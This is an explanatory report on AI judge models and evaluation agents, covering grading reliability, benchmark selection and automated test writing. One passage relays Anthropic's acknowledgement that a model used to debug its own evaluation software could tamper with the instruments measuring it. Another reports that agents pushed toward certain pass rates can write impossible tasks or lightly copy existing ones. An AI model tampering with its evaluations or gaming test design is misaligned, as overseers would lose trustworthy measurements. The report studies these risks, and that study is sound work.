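# AI systems that evaluate other AI systems, and whether they can replace human assessors

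## AI evaluators, human assessors and what it means for a test to be reliable

An AI evaluation is a planned set of tests that measures what an AI system, called the system under test, can do or how it tends to behave. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, buyers use the results to choose between products, and governments use them to judge whether a system is dangerous. Most current evaluations test large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge collections of it, or agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems face the same questions.

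Language models now do part of the work of testing other AI systems. A judge model grades or ranks another system's answers. An evaluation agent uses tools over many steps to plan, build, run or report an evaluation. Both take over work from human assessors, the people who design tests, grade answers or sign off an evaluation. How much they can take over varies between the tasks in an evaluation.

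### The jobs in an evaluation

| Job | What it involves | Who did it before 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the aim | Decide what question the results must answer, and define the construct, meaning the ability or property to measure | Researchers, developers or whoever paid for the evaluation |
| Choose or write tests | Pick existing benchmarks, or write new items with answers | Researchers and subject experts, who often reused human exams |
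| Run the tests | Send each item to the system under test and keep the transcript, the full record of what it said and did | Engineers, with scripts they wrote |
| Grade | Decide whether each answer is right, or how good it is | A script with an answer key; paid raters or experts for open-ended answers |
| Compare | Turn grades into a metric, such as the share of tasks solved, and set systems side by side | Researchers, with statistical software |
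| Report | Explain what the numbers support and where they fall short | Researchers |
| Recommend changes | Propose fixes to the system or the tests, or advise on release | Developers, outside reviewers, officials |

The early rows broadly follow the July 2026 *Best Practice* guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union wrote it for independent evaluators. It covers automated evaluation, where no person judges the individual answers. It explains how to set the aim, choose existing tests, run them and grade the answers, but not how to write new tests or interpret the results.

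Much grading was automated long before judge models arrived. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. It found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which a script checks an answer against a stored one. Only 13.0% used human ratings, and 17.1% used a judge model. People had a larger role in writing the items. Handcrafted items appeared in 43.3% of the benchmarks, while 42.6% reused older benchmarks and 31.2% included material generated by a language model (many drew on more than one source). The sample is weighted heavily towards its last years, when practice was already changing, so the share with model-generated material was presumably lower before 2023.

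Exact matching mostly moves human judgement earlier rather than removing it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the annotator, who labels the test set in advance, from the evaluator, who grades the system's output. Either can be a person or an AI. In a multiple-choice exam, the annotator makes all the judgements, so the evaluator can be a few lines of code. An essay question leaves most of the judgement to the evaluator, a role that judge models have taken on.

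### From word counts to evaluation agents

The first widely used automatic scores for open-ended text, BLEU (2002) for translation and ROUGE (2004) for summaries, measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference that a person wrote. They cost little to run and are repeatable, but *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that they work poorly where a good answer can take many forms. In 2022 researchers began to have language models write test questions in bulk. Judge models followed in 2023, when the researchers who built MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, used GPT-4 as a stand-in for human raters. Such a judge sees only the answer and the instructions that come with it. The agents of 2025 and 2026 can also open files, rerun code or look up a source before they give a verdict, and some of them design the tests.

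The usual reasons for automating evaluation are cost and speed. You et al. point out that human grading is slowest during training, when developers want it most often and a new version of the model may need scores continuously.

Volume is probably the harder constraint. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 for the February 2026 system card (the report that accompanies a model's release), it ran a set of 500 programming problems 25 times, producing 12,500 attempts on a single benchmark. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need more than 2,000 hours to read them all, which is over a working year. The International Network accepts that manual review at this scale is not always feasible. It recommends that evaluators supplement manual review with automated scanners and check them against human labels on a sample.

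Experts are scarce too. Bean and colleagues had 29 specialist reviewers for 2,189 candidate articles, so they first used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to narrow the set to 522. On 50 articles that people had also labelled, the model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed articles and wrongly kept ones, was 84%. That makes it a usable filter, but nobody will notice the relevant articles it missed unless they check the rejects.

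Human ratings are a less reliable standard than talk of replacing human assessors implies. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier reviews of how researchers collected human ratings of generated text, and describe vague instructions and criteria that changed meaning from one study to the next. They conclude that a judge model's agreement with human raters is weak support for the model if the ratings were poor, and that enthusiasm for judge models has outpaced the evidence. A judge model might more easily outperform poor human raters, but showing that it had would require some way to establish the correct grades.

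Automation also affects which tests people run. The International Network warns that people may drift towards tests a machine can score easily. This happens even to researchers who study the problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) excludes every benchmark that needed human grading, because there were 53 models to score.

### Five degrees of autonomy

Evaluations differ in how many of the jobs a machine holds. Five degrees cover the range.

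1. A fixed script. A program sends each item to the system under test, compares the output with a stored answer and counts the matches. People have made every decision beforehand.
2. A judge model with a human rubric. People write the questions and a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer must contain. The judge model reads each answer against the rubric and returns a grade.
3. An agent running human-chosen tests. People pick the tests. The agent sets up the software, launches the runs, repairs faults, reads transcripts and analyses the scores.
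4. An agent that also designs the tests. A person supplies a topic, or only general rules, and the agent writes the tasks, the model answers and the grading criteria.
5. An agent that acts on its own findings. It alters the system under test, plans the next round or decides on release without waiting for a person's approval.

Fixed scripts and judge models are in ordinary use, and at least one leading laboratory uses agents to run tests chosen by humans. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating the same model, to analyse results and to fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a model with bad aims could tamper with the instruments that measure it, and that hurried staff may accept code changes they do not fully understand. It judged the risk insignificant for that model, partly because it had found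 no sign of such aims, although that finding came from the same evaluation process. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included an automated audit of the model's behaviour alongside human-run tests and work by outside testers.

Agents that design tests are still experimental. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a research agent defines the construct, drafts several ways to measure it, gathers sources, and turns one design into runnable tasks with reference solutions. Other agents attempt the tasks, and a judge model grades them against criteria that the research agent wrote. The experiments vary human involvement from no feedback to a person who inspects each round and directs the next. With no feedback, the definition, questions, answer key and marking scheme all come from the same agent, so a misunderstanding in the definition can carry through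 to the rest without being checked against anything a person wrote. The field is so new that *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) presents its collection of 20 agents, each with five test scenarios, as the first benchmark for this kind of work that its authors know of.

Firms have long had software that acts on test results by blocking a release when a test fails, but a person fixed that rule in advance. There is little evidence for agents that choose the response themselves. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a language model, rates how independently AI worked on each part of the project, including model evaluation. Its top level, where AI sets research objectives and coordinates the work across stages, is a reference point that the project did not demonstrate. The January version of the survey by You and colleagues places judges that rewrite their own rubrics as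 they go among the most advanced, and lists keeping them stable as an open problem.

*ZGCM-1* notes that a higher degree on its scale does not mean a better evaluation, and that independence in one narrow subtask does not carry over to the whole category. An agent may run tests correctly but be bad at deciding which ones matter. People also have trouble with the later stages of evaluation. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) divides evaluation inside companies into seven stages and identifies grading and the pass-or-block decision that follows as the typical weak points.

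### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result. Validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure and supports the conclusions people draw from it. Chehbouni and colleagues link low reliability to random error and low validity to systematic error. Random error makes scores vary from one run to the next, but it averages out over many runs. Systematic error pushes scores in the same direction every time, so repeating the test doesn't reduce it, and a test with systematic error can still be reliable.

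Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for. BBQ, a benchmark developers use to measure social bias, shows how a test can fall short. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the last is correct. The answer "John" may reflect a stereotype about men, or the model may just be bad at detecting when the text does not settle the question.

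BBQ's accuracy score has much of what makes a test reliable. Every item has one right option, so the score doesn't depend on a grader's mood or taste. When Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an older collection of results, the rankings on ten shared benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means identical order. This is modest support, because only three models appeared in both collections and the figure describes the ten benchmarks together. However, the model rankings from BBQ accuracy resembled those of reasoning benchmarks more closely than those of other bias benchmarks, with a gap in average correlation of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Some of this could reflect general ability, which raises scores on many tests at once and which the researchers did not control for. Still, the gym question makes the result plausible. BBQ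 accuracy is often the only bias figure that developers publish with a new commercial model, so a reader may mistake better reasoning for less prejudice.

The choice of grader can also affect construct validity. Desai and colleagues studied what makes two benchmarks rank models alike. Matching on whether they used a judge model strongly predicted similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.526), while testing the same concept, such as reasoning or refusal, did not (−0.058). The study compared different benchmarks rather than the same questions under two graders, so the judge model may not be the whole cause. Even so, the result is reason enough to treat a change of grader as a change to the test.

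External validity is whether results under test conditions hold in real use. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics problems from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model will handle larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks. Language models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test.

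### Agreement between graders and Cohen's kappa

When two graders mark the same answers, whether two people or a person and a judge model, the obvious measure is the share on which they agree. It flatters them when most answers deserve the same grade. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Zero means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

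Suppose two graders each pass 90% of answers and agree on 85%. If each passed answers at random at that rate, both would pass an answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17. Out of 200 answers, each grader fails 20, but they both fail the same answer only 5 times, compared with 2 expected by chance. They barely agree on which answers are bad, and finding bad answers is usually the reason for using a second grader. If each had passed half the answers and they had still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.70.

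Kappa thus depends on the mix of answers as well as on the graders, so values from different test sets cannot be compared directly. It also treats the two graders as equals, so it goes up when both make the same mistake. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists kappa, along with accuracy and rank correlation, as a measure of a judge model's validity, but using it that way is only as sound as the human labels the model is compared with. Experts do not always agree on such labels. When pairs of Bean and colleagues' reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average on a related kappa statistic was 0.524.

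Other reliability statistics are appealing because they need no second grader, but they can be badly misleading. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which reflects how far the checklist points rank answers alike, was 0.52 for both the judge model's verdicts and the error-free ones. The coefficient depended far more on the set of answers than on the judge. In simulations that held the judge's error rate constant, changing only how widely the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

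It hid the judge model's leniency. The model credited 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so a pass mark applied to its scores would let through more answers than the same pass mark applied to correct scores. Zhu recommends reporting those two error rates directly, which requires at least a sample of answers whose correct grades are already known.

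## Choosing what to measure and which existing benchmarks to use

Evaluators have to decide which questions to ask before they grade any answers, usually by choosing among hundreds of published benchmarks. Careful grading cannot make up for a bad choice. AI systems can now find benchmarks and set them up with little help, but there is much less evidence that they choose well.

### From a question to a construct

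A company that wants to know whether a model is good enough at mathematics to check invoices first has to define "good at mathematics", then find a test of it. Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into a phenomenon (the construct), a task, a metric and the claim made from the result. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is to solve primary school word problems, and the metric is exact matching. The company would have to ask whether a model that can solve word problems can also check invoices. It should also ask whether a model could lose marks for reasons unrelated to mathematics. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a structured format, so a model that knows the answer can still lose marks for formatting it incorrectly.

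A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Most described several abilities together, which the reviewers recommend measuring separately. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. A person or AI agent who picks a benchmark by its description is therefore often relying on a claim that its developers haven't supported with evidence.

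### Difficulty, saturation and contamination

A benchmark can measure the right construct and still be useless for comparing the models being evaluated. A question that every model passes, or every model fails, cannot distinguish between them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the benchmark's apparent ceiling. They call it stagnation when the scores cluster well below the ceiling, in which case the scores of better models may still spread out.

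Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models divided by the gap's standard error. A value near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to replace the number of questions with its square root when calculating the standard error, which they did to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on 10,000 questions. By the usual formula, the standard error of the gap is about 0.44 percentage points, so the gap is real and the index is practically zero. With the square root, the 10,000 questions count as 100, the standard error rises to 4.4 points and the index rises to 0.81. When the researchers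 used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the order from most to least saturated changed little (a correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the number of questions.

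Contamination is harder to check because developers rarely publish their training data. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing old test material makes it more likely that a model has already seen the questions. A private test set reduces that risk but may not prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because they had only four private ones.

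### Picking a subset and setting weights

Running everything that passes these checks may cost too much, especially for agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent roughly $40,000 testing agents on nine benchmarks, running each configuration once. Evaluators therefore look for a small set of questions that gives nearly the same result as the full set.

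Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, showed that 100 curated questions could be enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 14,000 questions. Their method uses item response theory, a branch of exam statistics that estimates how hard each question is and how able each model is from past results. According to *Scales++* (2025), the estimates used results from 319 earlier models and came within 2% of the full score on average. A successor, metabench, shrank a collection of benchmarks to under 3% of its size, but needed results from more than 5,000 models. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) chooses questions to suit the ability a model has shown so far, as some computerised school exams do.

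Methods that predict a model's benchmark score from a small sample of questions learn from older models' results, but evaluators mostly want to test new models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 questions per model. When the new models resembled the old ones, a random sample combined with a simple regression cut the error by 37% compared with averaging the sample. The best method from *tinyBenchmarks* cut it by 30%, so carefully selecting questions added little. When the new models were stronger than any used to fit the method, most methods did no better than the plain average.

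A subset of a benchmark's tasks preserves the ranking of models better than their scores. Ndzomga's rule is to keep only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share p of agents solves a task, the information it gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when half succeed. The rule removed 44–70% of tasks. Across tests with different agents, software and dates, the best selection methods kept a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark, but the share of variation in scores they explained fell from 0.90 to 0.54 in the worst case. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) similarly reports that careful choice of tasks for its 40-task subset did little for the ranking but reduced the error in the scores.

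A cheap benchmark can also stand in for an expensive one. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, used about 100 short questions from ordinary benchmarks to predict scores on four agent benchmarks. Across 14 models the average error was under 4 percentage points, and the method ordered about 85% of pairs correctly for less than 1% of the cost. (*EvalBuilder* (2026) has language models write new stand-in questions instead.)

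In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model accounted for most of the variation in scores. Five benchmarks were enough to estimate the other scores with a median error of 3.9 points, although the researchers chose the five using the same data. In a stricter test on newly released models, estimates from five known scores had a median error of 4.8 points. The researchers caution that a predictable score does not make a benchmark unnecessary, since running it can show where a model fails or whether the model has seen the questions before.

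They also used a language model, GPT-5.5, to make the predictions. Its median error was 3.5 points with the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 points without them. Some of its accuracy evidently came from recalled information about those models and benchmarks, which is a reason for caution about an agent's claims that particular tests will be informative.

The last step is to decide how much each question counts. Weighting them equally is also a decision, since an average over 500 coding questions and 50 legal ones is then mostly a coding score.

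### One-Eval: from a request to a test plan

*One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that turns a plain-language request into a plan ready to run. A language model first extracts the subject area, any benchmarks the user named, the model under test and other preferences. The system then searches a gallery of 77 benchmarks that its developers had confirmed would run. If too few match the request, it searches Hugging Face, a public website for models and datasets. Finally, it downloads the data, identifies the question and answer columns, and recommends metrics.

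In the developers' example, a user wanted broad coverage of general knowledge and a check on light reasoning. The system's plan included MMLU, GSM8K and three other familiar benchmarks. They fit the request, but MMLU dates from 2020 and GSM8K from 2021. The choice follows from the system's instructions to its language model to prefer public, widely used benchmarks, which have had the most opportunity to leak into training data. The criteria that Shen and colleagues list for the system include match to the request, cost, redundancy and whether the data will run, but not saturation or contamination.

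Another instruction could distort what a benchmark measures. It tells the language model to recommend only the most representative part of a dataset that has several, or the first one listed if it cannot tell which is most representative. According to the same instruction, MMLU, which covers many school and professional subjects, normally needs all its parts. The system includes settings that have been checked for common benchmarks, so the risk is mainly with less familiar ones, where a test of general knowledge could be reduced to a single subject.

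The developers tested the system on 100 requests without human correction. It found at least one candidate benchmark for 99, chose the right data settings for 85, and completed the plan with a task type and metrics for 84. The median time was about 11 minutes. The system can save a lot of tedious work, but these figures don't measure whether the benchmarks it chose suited the requests. For example, a trivia quiz chosen for a request about medical safety would count as a success if it loaded correctly.

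The system leaves the user to judge whether the benchmarks are suitable. In normal use, it pauses to show a draft plan and the reasons for it, and the user can approve the plan, edit it, reword the request or add a private benchmark. Another agent reads the user's comments and decides whether to continue or go back to an earlier step. It can also record an approval so that the same kind of warning does not interrupt the user again. This works if the user can recognise a bad plan, but people who need help finding benchmarks may not be able to.

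### EvalResearchBench: testing the choice itself

*EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents could design a small evaluation that gives the same results as large, established ones. It used nine agents, each built on a different language model. Each agent had three hours, $100 for its own reasoning and $100 for trial runs. It had to submit at least 100 questions on coding, office work and reasoning, along with the grading code and weights. It could reuse existing questions or write new ones.

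The results had to match 14 target benchmarks, including versions of SWE-bench (repairing real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions). Each agent could see the scores for six targets and experiment on four of the 13 candidate models. The other eight targets' scores and nine models stayed hidden. Once an agent submitted its design, the researchers froze the design and ran it on all 13 models, with a limit of $120 in total and $30 per model.

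They compared the results with the targets in two ways. Pairwise agreement is the share of model pairs that the new evaluation puts in the same order as the target. A tie in the new evaluation counts as half, so giving every model the same mark yields 50%. The other measure, which the researchers call Score, is 100 times Lin's concordance correlation coefficient:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of measured scores + variance of target scores + (difference between the means)²)

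It reaches 1 only if every measured score equals its target score.

Pairwise agreement and concordance can differ widely. Suppose three models score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the target, and 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 on the new evaluation. All three pairs are in the right order, so pairwise agreement is 100%. The covariance is 0.0067, the variances are 0.0017 and 0.0267, and the means differ by 0.45. Concordance is therefore 0.0133 / (0.0017 + 0.0267 + 0.2025), or about 0.06. Most of the penalty comes from the difference in means, but subtracting 0.45 from every measured score would still raise concordance only to 0.47, because the measured scores are too close together.

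A buyer could safely use the new evaluation to choose the best of the three models. It would not suit a regulator who requires extra safeguards for models scoring above 0.5, because all three models score above 0.5 on the new evaluation but only one does on the target.

### How well the agents chose

The researchers also built a comparison without an agent. They selected 16 public sources, set a quota for each, and drew 120 questions at random within those quotas, with equal weights. The table covers the 12 models with complete results on this sample and omits one agent because funding for its evaluation ran out.

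| Who designed the evaluation | Pairwise agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 76.1% | 22.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.2% | 17.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.1% | 21.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.5% | 20.5 |
| People (random sample of 120) | 68.3% | 13.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 65.0% | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.8% | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.5% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6% | 17.1 |

On all 13 models, the two best designs ordered about 75% of pairs the same way the targets did. The researchers calculated that no design could exceed 91.2%, because the targets disagree with one another and each design gives only one score per subject area. A useless evaluation would get 50%. The best agent covered about 60% of the distance from that baseline to the ceiling, and the random sample covered about 44%.

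The random sample is a stronger baseline than its name suggests, because people chose its sources and quotas. In coding, it ordered 75% of pairs correctly, more than any agent's design. It did so partly with old material such as HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that Akhtar and colleagues cite as an example of rapid saturation. The old material probably still helped because the candidates ranged from a fairly small open model to GPT-6 Astra, and a benchmark that cannot separate the best models may still separate strong models from weak ones.

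Every design had a low Score, partly because some of the targets have incompatible scales. Two of the coding benchmarks share six models, which average 0.75% on one and 87.6% on the other, so no single coding score could match both. When the researchers kept only the eight targets with more compatible scales, the top Score rose to 33, which is still low, and the leader changed from Astra to Fable 5.1.

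### Where the designs failed

Agents had to set a maximum length for each answer, and many models reached it before they finished. On Astra's eight spreadsheet tasks, 46 of 96 responses reached the limit without a final answer. These tasks were still among the most useful in Astra's design. Without them, its Score for office work would have been 32 points lower. They seem to have measured both spreadsheet skill and the ability to finish within the limit, and agreement with the targets cannot show how much each contributed.

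Some designs were too expensive. The agent running Claude Fable 5 used up the assessment budget after producing 20 of the 39 required scores (13 models in three areas). The number of questions was a poor guide to cost. Running Grok's 107 questions on all the models cost $8.63, while running Fable 5.1's 110 questions cost $109.41. Grok had chosen short problems that code could grade, while Fable 5.1 kept longer professional tasks, some of which needed a judge model.

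Grok lowered its overall Score by tuning its question weights on only three models and 20 office-work questions, which was too little data. The agent sorted the questions by which of the three visible models passed them, then searched for weights that reproduced the known scores. Those scores were close together on one target, so it put most of the weight on questions that all three models had passed. Six questions ended up with 94% of the weight, and three of the strongest candidates all scored 100%. When the researchers gave the same answers equal weights, Grok's Score rose from 22 to 37, which would have been by far the highest in the table, and its pairwise agreement barely changed.

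Fitting the visible targets did not guarantee success on the hidden ones. Fable 5.1 had the highest average Score on the visible targets (23.4) but came fourth on the hidden ones (20.9), where Grok led with 26.1. The drop was larger on some individual targets. Astra, Kimi K3 and Fable 5.1 had Scores between 55 and 64 on Humanity's Last Exam, the only visible reasoning target, but between 4 and 8 on a hidden reasoning target that uses long documents. They still ordered 67–79% of pairs correctly on the hidden target, so they had recovered much of the ranking but not the scale.

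### What agreement with benchmarks can establish

Each agent had only one run, and another run might have produced different questions and weights, so the results are better evidence about the nine designs than about the models. Small gaps in the table, such as Fable 5.1's lead of 0.2 percentage points over the random sample, mean little. When the researchers repeatedly drew 90 of Astra's 112 questions at random, its pairwise agreement varied with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, even though the models and answers stayed the same.

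The larger limitation is that *EvalResearchBench* treats established benchmarks as ground truth. If a target benchmark is contaminated, a design that reproduces its ranking will also reproduce the effect of the contamination, and a design that corrects for it will score lower. People also chose the three subject areas and all 14 targets before the agents began. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can build a cheaper version of a measurement people have already chosen. Neither this experiment nor the *One-Eval* trial tests whether an agent can work out what to measure for a particular use, such as checking a company's invoices.

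## Writing new test questions and checking that they are sound

When no existing benchmark fits, or when models have probably seen the ones that do, evaluators have to write new questions. Each question needs a correct answer or a grader that can recognise one, and a task for an agent also needs the files and software it depends on. Language models can now produce all of this in minutes. Checking it is harder, because an answer key can be just as fluent when the model that wrote it misunderstands the subject.

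### AutoBencher: searching for topics that models find hard

A model that writes questions from memory gets some answers wrong, cannot write questions harder than it can answer, and tends to pick well-known topics. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) addresses the first two problems by giving the question writer, GPT-4, material that the models under test do not get. For history questions, GPT-4 works from Wikipedia articles that contain the answers. For mathematics, it writes Python code along with each question, and the code's output becomes the answer.

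To get beyond well-known topics, the researchers turned the choice of topic into a search. They began by stating the properties a good benchmark should have and expressing each as a number:

- Salience is a yes-or-no condition. A history topic qualifies if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.
- Difficulty is the error rate of the best model.
- Separability is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy.
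- Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' accuracies on the new questions and the accuracies that older benchmarks would predict.

Among salient topics, the system looks for the highest value of novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability. The search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes five topics, such as important events in the Second World War.
2. The system drops any topic that is not salient.
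3. GPT-4 writes 50 questions on each remaining topic.
4. One model answers them, and the system records its accuracy on each topic.
5. GPT-4 reads the record and proposes five more topics on which it expects low accuracy.
6. After eight rounds, the system computes the full formula for every topic, and GPT-4 writes a larger set of questions on the winner.

A run cost about $15. The best model's error rate was 10% on existing history questions. It rose to 26% when GPT-4 proposed history topics without seeing earlier results, and to 44% with the full search.

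Separability gives some protection against faulty questions. Suppose three models score 90%, 60% and 60% on one topic, and 20% each on another. The second topic has a much higher difficulty score (0.8 against 0.1), but its separability is zero because the models all score the same. Before novelty is added, the first topic totals 1.43 and the second 0.8. This helps if all the models failed the second topic because its answer key was wrong. Novelty can raise the score of faulty questions, because random errors in an answer key scramble the ranking of models, and the formula counts a scrambled ranking as new information.

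One of the paper's main findings is that Gemini Pro ranked seven places lower than expected on questions about the Permian extinction, which Li and colleagues present as a gap in its knowledge. They print two randomly drawn questions from that set, and both are poor. One, about carbon isotopes, is garbled. The other is about what happened to ammonoids, a group of extinct sea animals, during the extinction, but its stored answer describes an event 10 million years earlier. Two questions are too few to discredit the whole set, but some of Gemini's errors may have come from faulty questions.

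Online workers who checked the generated questions found an error rate of 5%, ranging from 3% in mathematics and economics to 7.2% in science. Li and colleagues compare this with 1–5% in datasets made by people. A question can also have a correct answer but not fit its topic. The two sample questions for "probability of two dependent events" both involve independent events, such as rolling a die and then tossing a coin. Checking the answer key would not reveal this problem, because the answers are correct.

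### Benchmark Agent: from a sentence to a finished benchmark

AutoBencher automated the search, but people still had to define what made a benchmark good. *BenchAgents* (2024) divided the work between agents for planning, writing, checking and scoring, and let developers give feedback. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Benchmark Agent, which builds a benchmark from just a request, such as one for a test of how well models understand spoken conversations in mixed languages.

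Benchmark Agent mostly adapts existing data. Its planner splits the request into subtasks, finds datasets that might suit each one and drafts a plan for converting them. It scores each plan on whether it fits the subtask, whether the conversion is likely to work and whether the result would still test the intended skill. If no plan is workable, the planner redesigns the subtask. An executor then converts the items one at a time, using tools such as text-to-speech software. It checks each item's purpose and format, repairs or discards any that fail, and draws replacements until it has enough.

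The researchers used the system to build 15 benchmarks. In the five they examined most closely, human experts accepted 96–99% of the items as correct, clear, answerable and relevant. In the two benchmarks they timed, the system took 12 to 18 seconds per item, compared with five or six minutes for a person. However, a judge model gave the five benchmarks only 30 to 51 out of 100 for how much they challenged the intended skill, and 50 to 69 for whether answering required that skill. For example, a question about a painting can be clear, correct and relevant but answerable without looking at the painting.

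Checking the conversion plans mattered more than checking the finished items. When the researchers removed the final check on items, the judge model's overall mark fell by one or two points on each of three benchmarks. Removing the check on plans lowered the mark by 22 points on a benchmark that combined text, images and sound, 8 on a text benchmark and 1 on an art benchmark. A bad plan produces items that are all wrong in the same way, and checking items one at a time can easily miss that.

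For programming tasks, running the code is a firmer check. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) had agents find suitable software problems, build a working environment for each and test it again in a fresh environment. Each problem took 36 minutes and cost $0.79 on average. They caution that a task that runs may still be invalid in other ways.

### Why difficulty is a poor target on its own

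Developers want hard benchmarks to avoid saturation, but scores also drop when tasks are broken, for example because a file is missing, the answer key is wrong or the grader rejects valid answers. If a model solves 90% of sound tasks but 30% of the tasks in a benchmark are impossible, its score falls to 63%, and evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether the tasks were hard or broken. An agent told only to make models fail can succeed by writing impossible tasks.

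Asking an AI to write tasks with a moderate pass rate removes its incentive to write impossible ones, but gives it an incentive to copy existing ones. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents existing tasks and records of DeepSeek V4 Pro attempting them. For each existing task, the agent had 45 minutes to write a new one that DeepSeek would solve one to four times in six attempts. The new tasks were meant for training, and a model learns little from a task it always or never solves.

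The agents missed that range with 75–85% of their tasks, and none scored above 20 out of 100 overall. DeepSeek, writing tasks for itself, hit the range most often, with 12 of 48. Only five of those 12 passed the check for defects, such as copying the original with new names and numbers. Luo and colleagues point out that staying close to the original is the easiest way to get a similar pass rate.

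### AutoBenchmark: propose, solve and review

Meta's AutoBenchmark, the system behind the experiments in *Aligning Autoresearch*, combines a search for hard tasks with a review that can reject them. Each run lasts ten iterations, and each iteration produces a benchmark of ten tasks for AI research agents. In every iteration:

1. The research agent proposes or revises the tasks, their grading criteria and a reference solution to each.
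2. The system runs the reference solutions through the real grader. If they score below 0.9, the agent has to repair its work, with up to ten submissions per iteration.
3. Two solvers attempt each task once, and a judge model grades their answers.
4. Judge models review the benchmark for construct validity, correctness, feasibility, usefulness and overall quality.
5. The next iteration starts from the benchmark with the lowest solver score among those that passed all five reviews.

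Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, was the research agent, one of the solvers, the grader and all five reviewers. The other solver was a smaller Meta model, Muse Glimmer. The researchers also ran Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning after every iteration and Claude Opus 5 on the final choice, and the research agent never saw either model's results. These held-out solvers show whether a benchmark is hard in general or only for the models used to develop it.

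The researchers compared four levels of human direction. At the first level, the agent received only general rules and chose the subject itself. At the second, a person stated the aim in one sentence. At the third, a person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material. At the fourth, a person also read the results partway through and told the agent what to change.

Two of the benchmarks tested direction at the start of a run. In Rebuttal Bench, the task is to judge whether an author's reply to a peer reviewer resolves the criticism. In Graveyard Bench, an agent has to propose research ideas, which are checked to see whether earlier studies have ruled them out. The table gives the held-out solvers' scores, where lower means harder.

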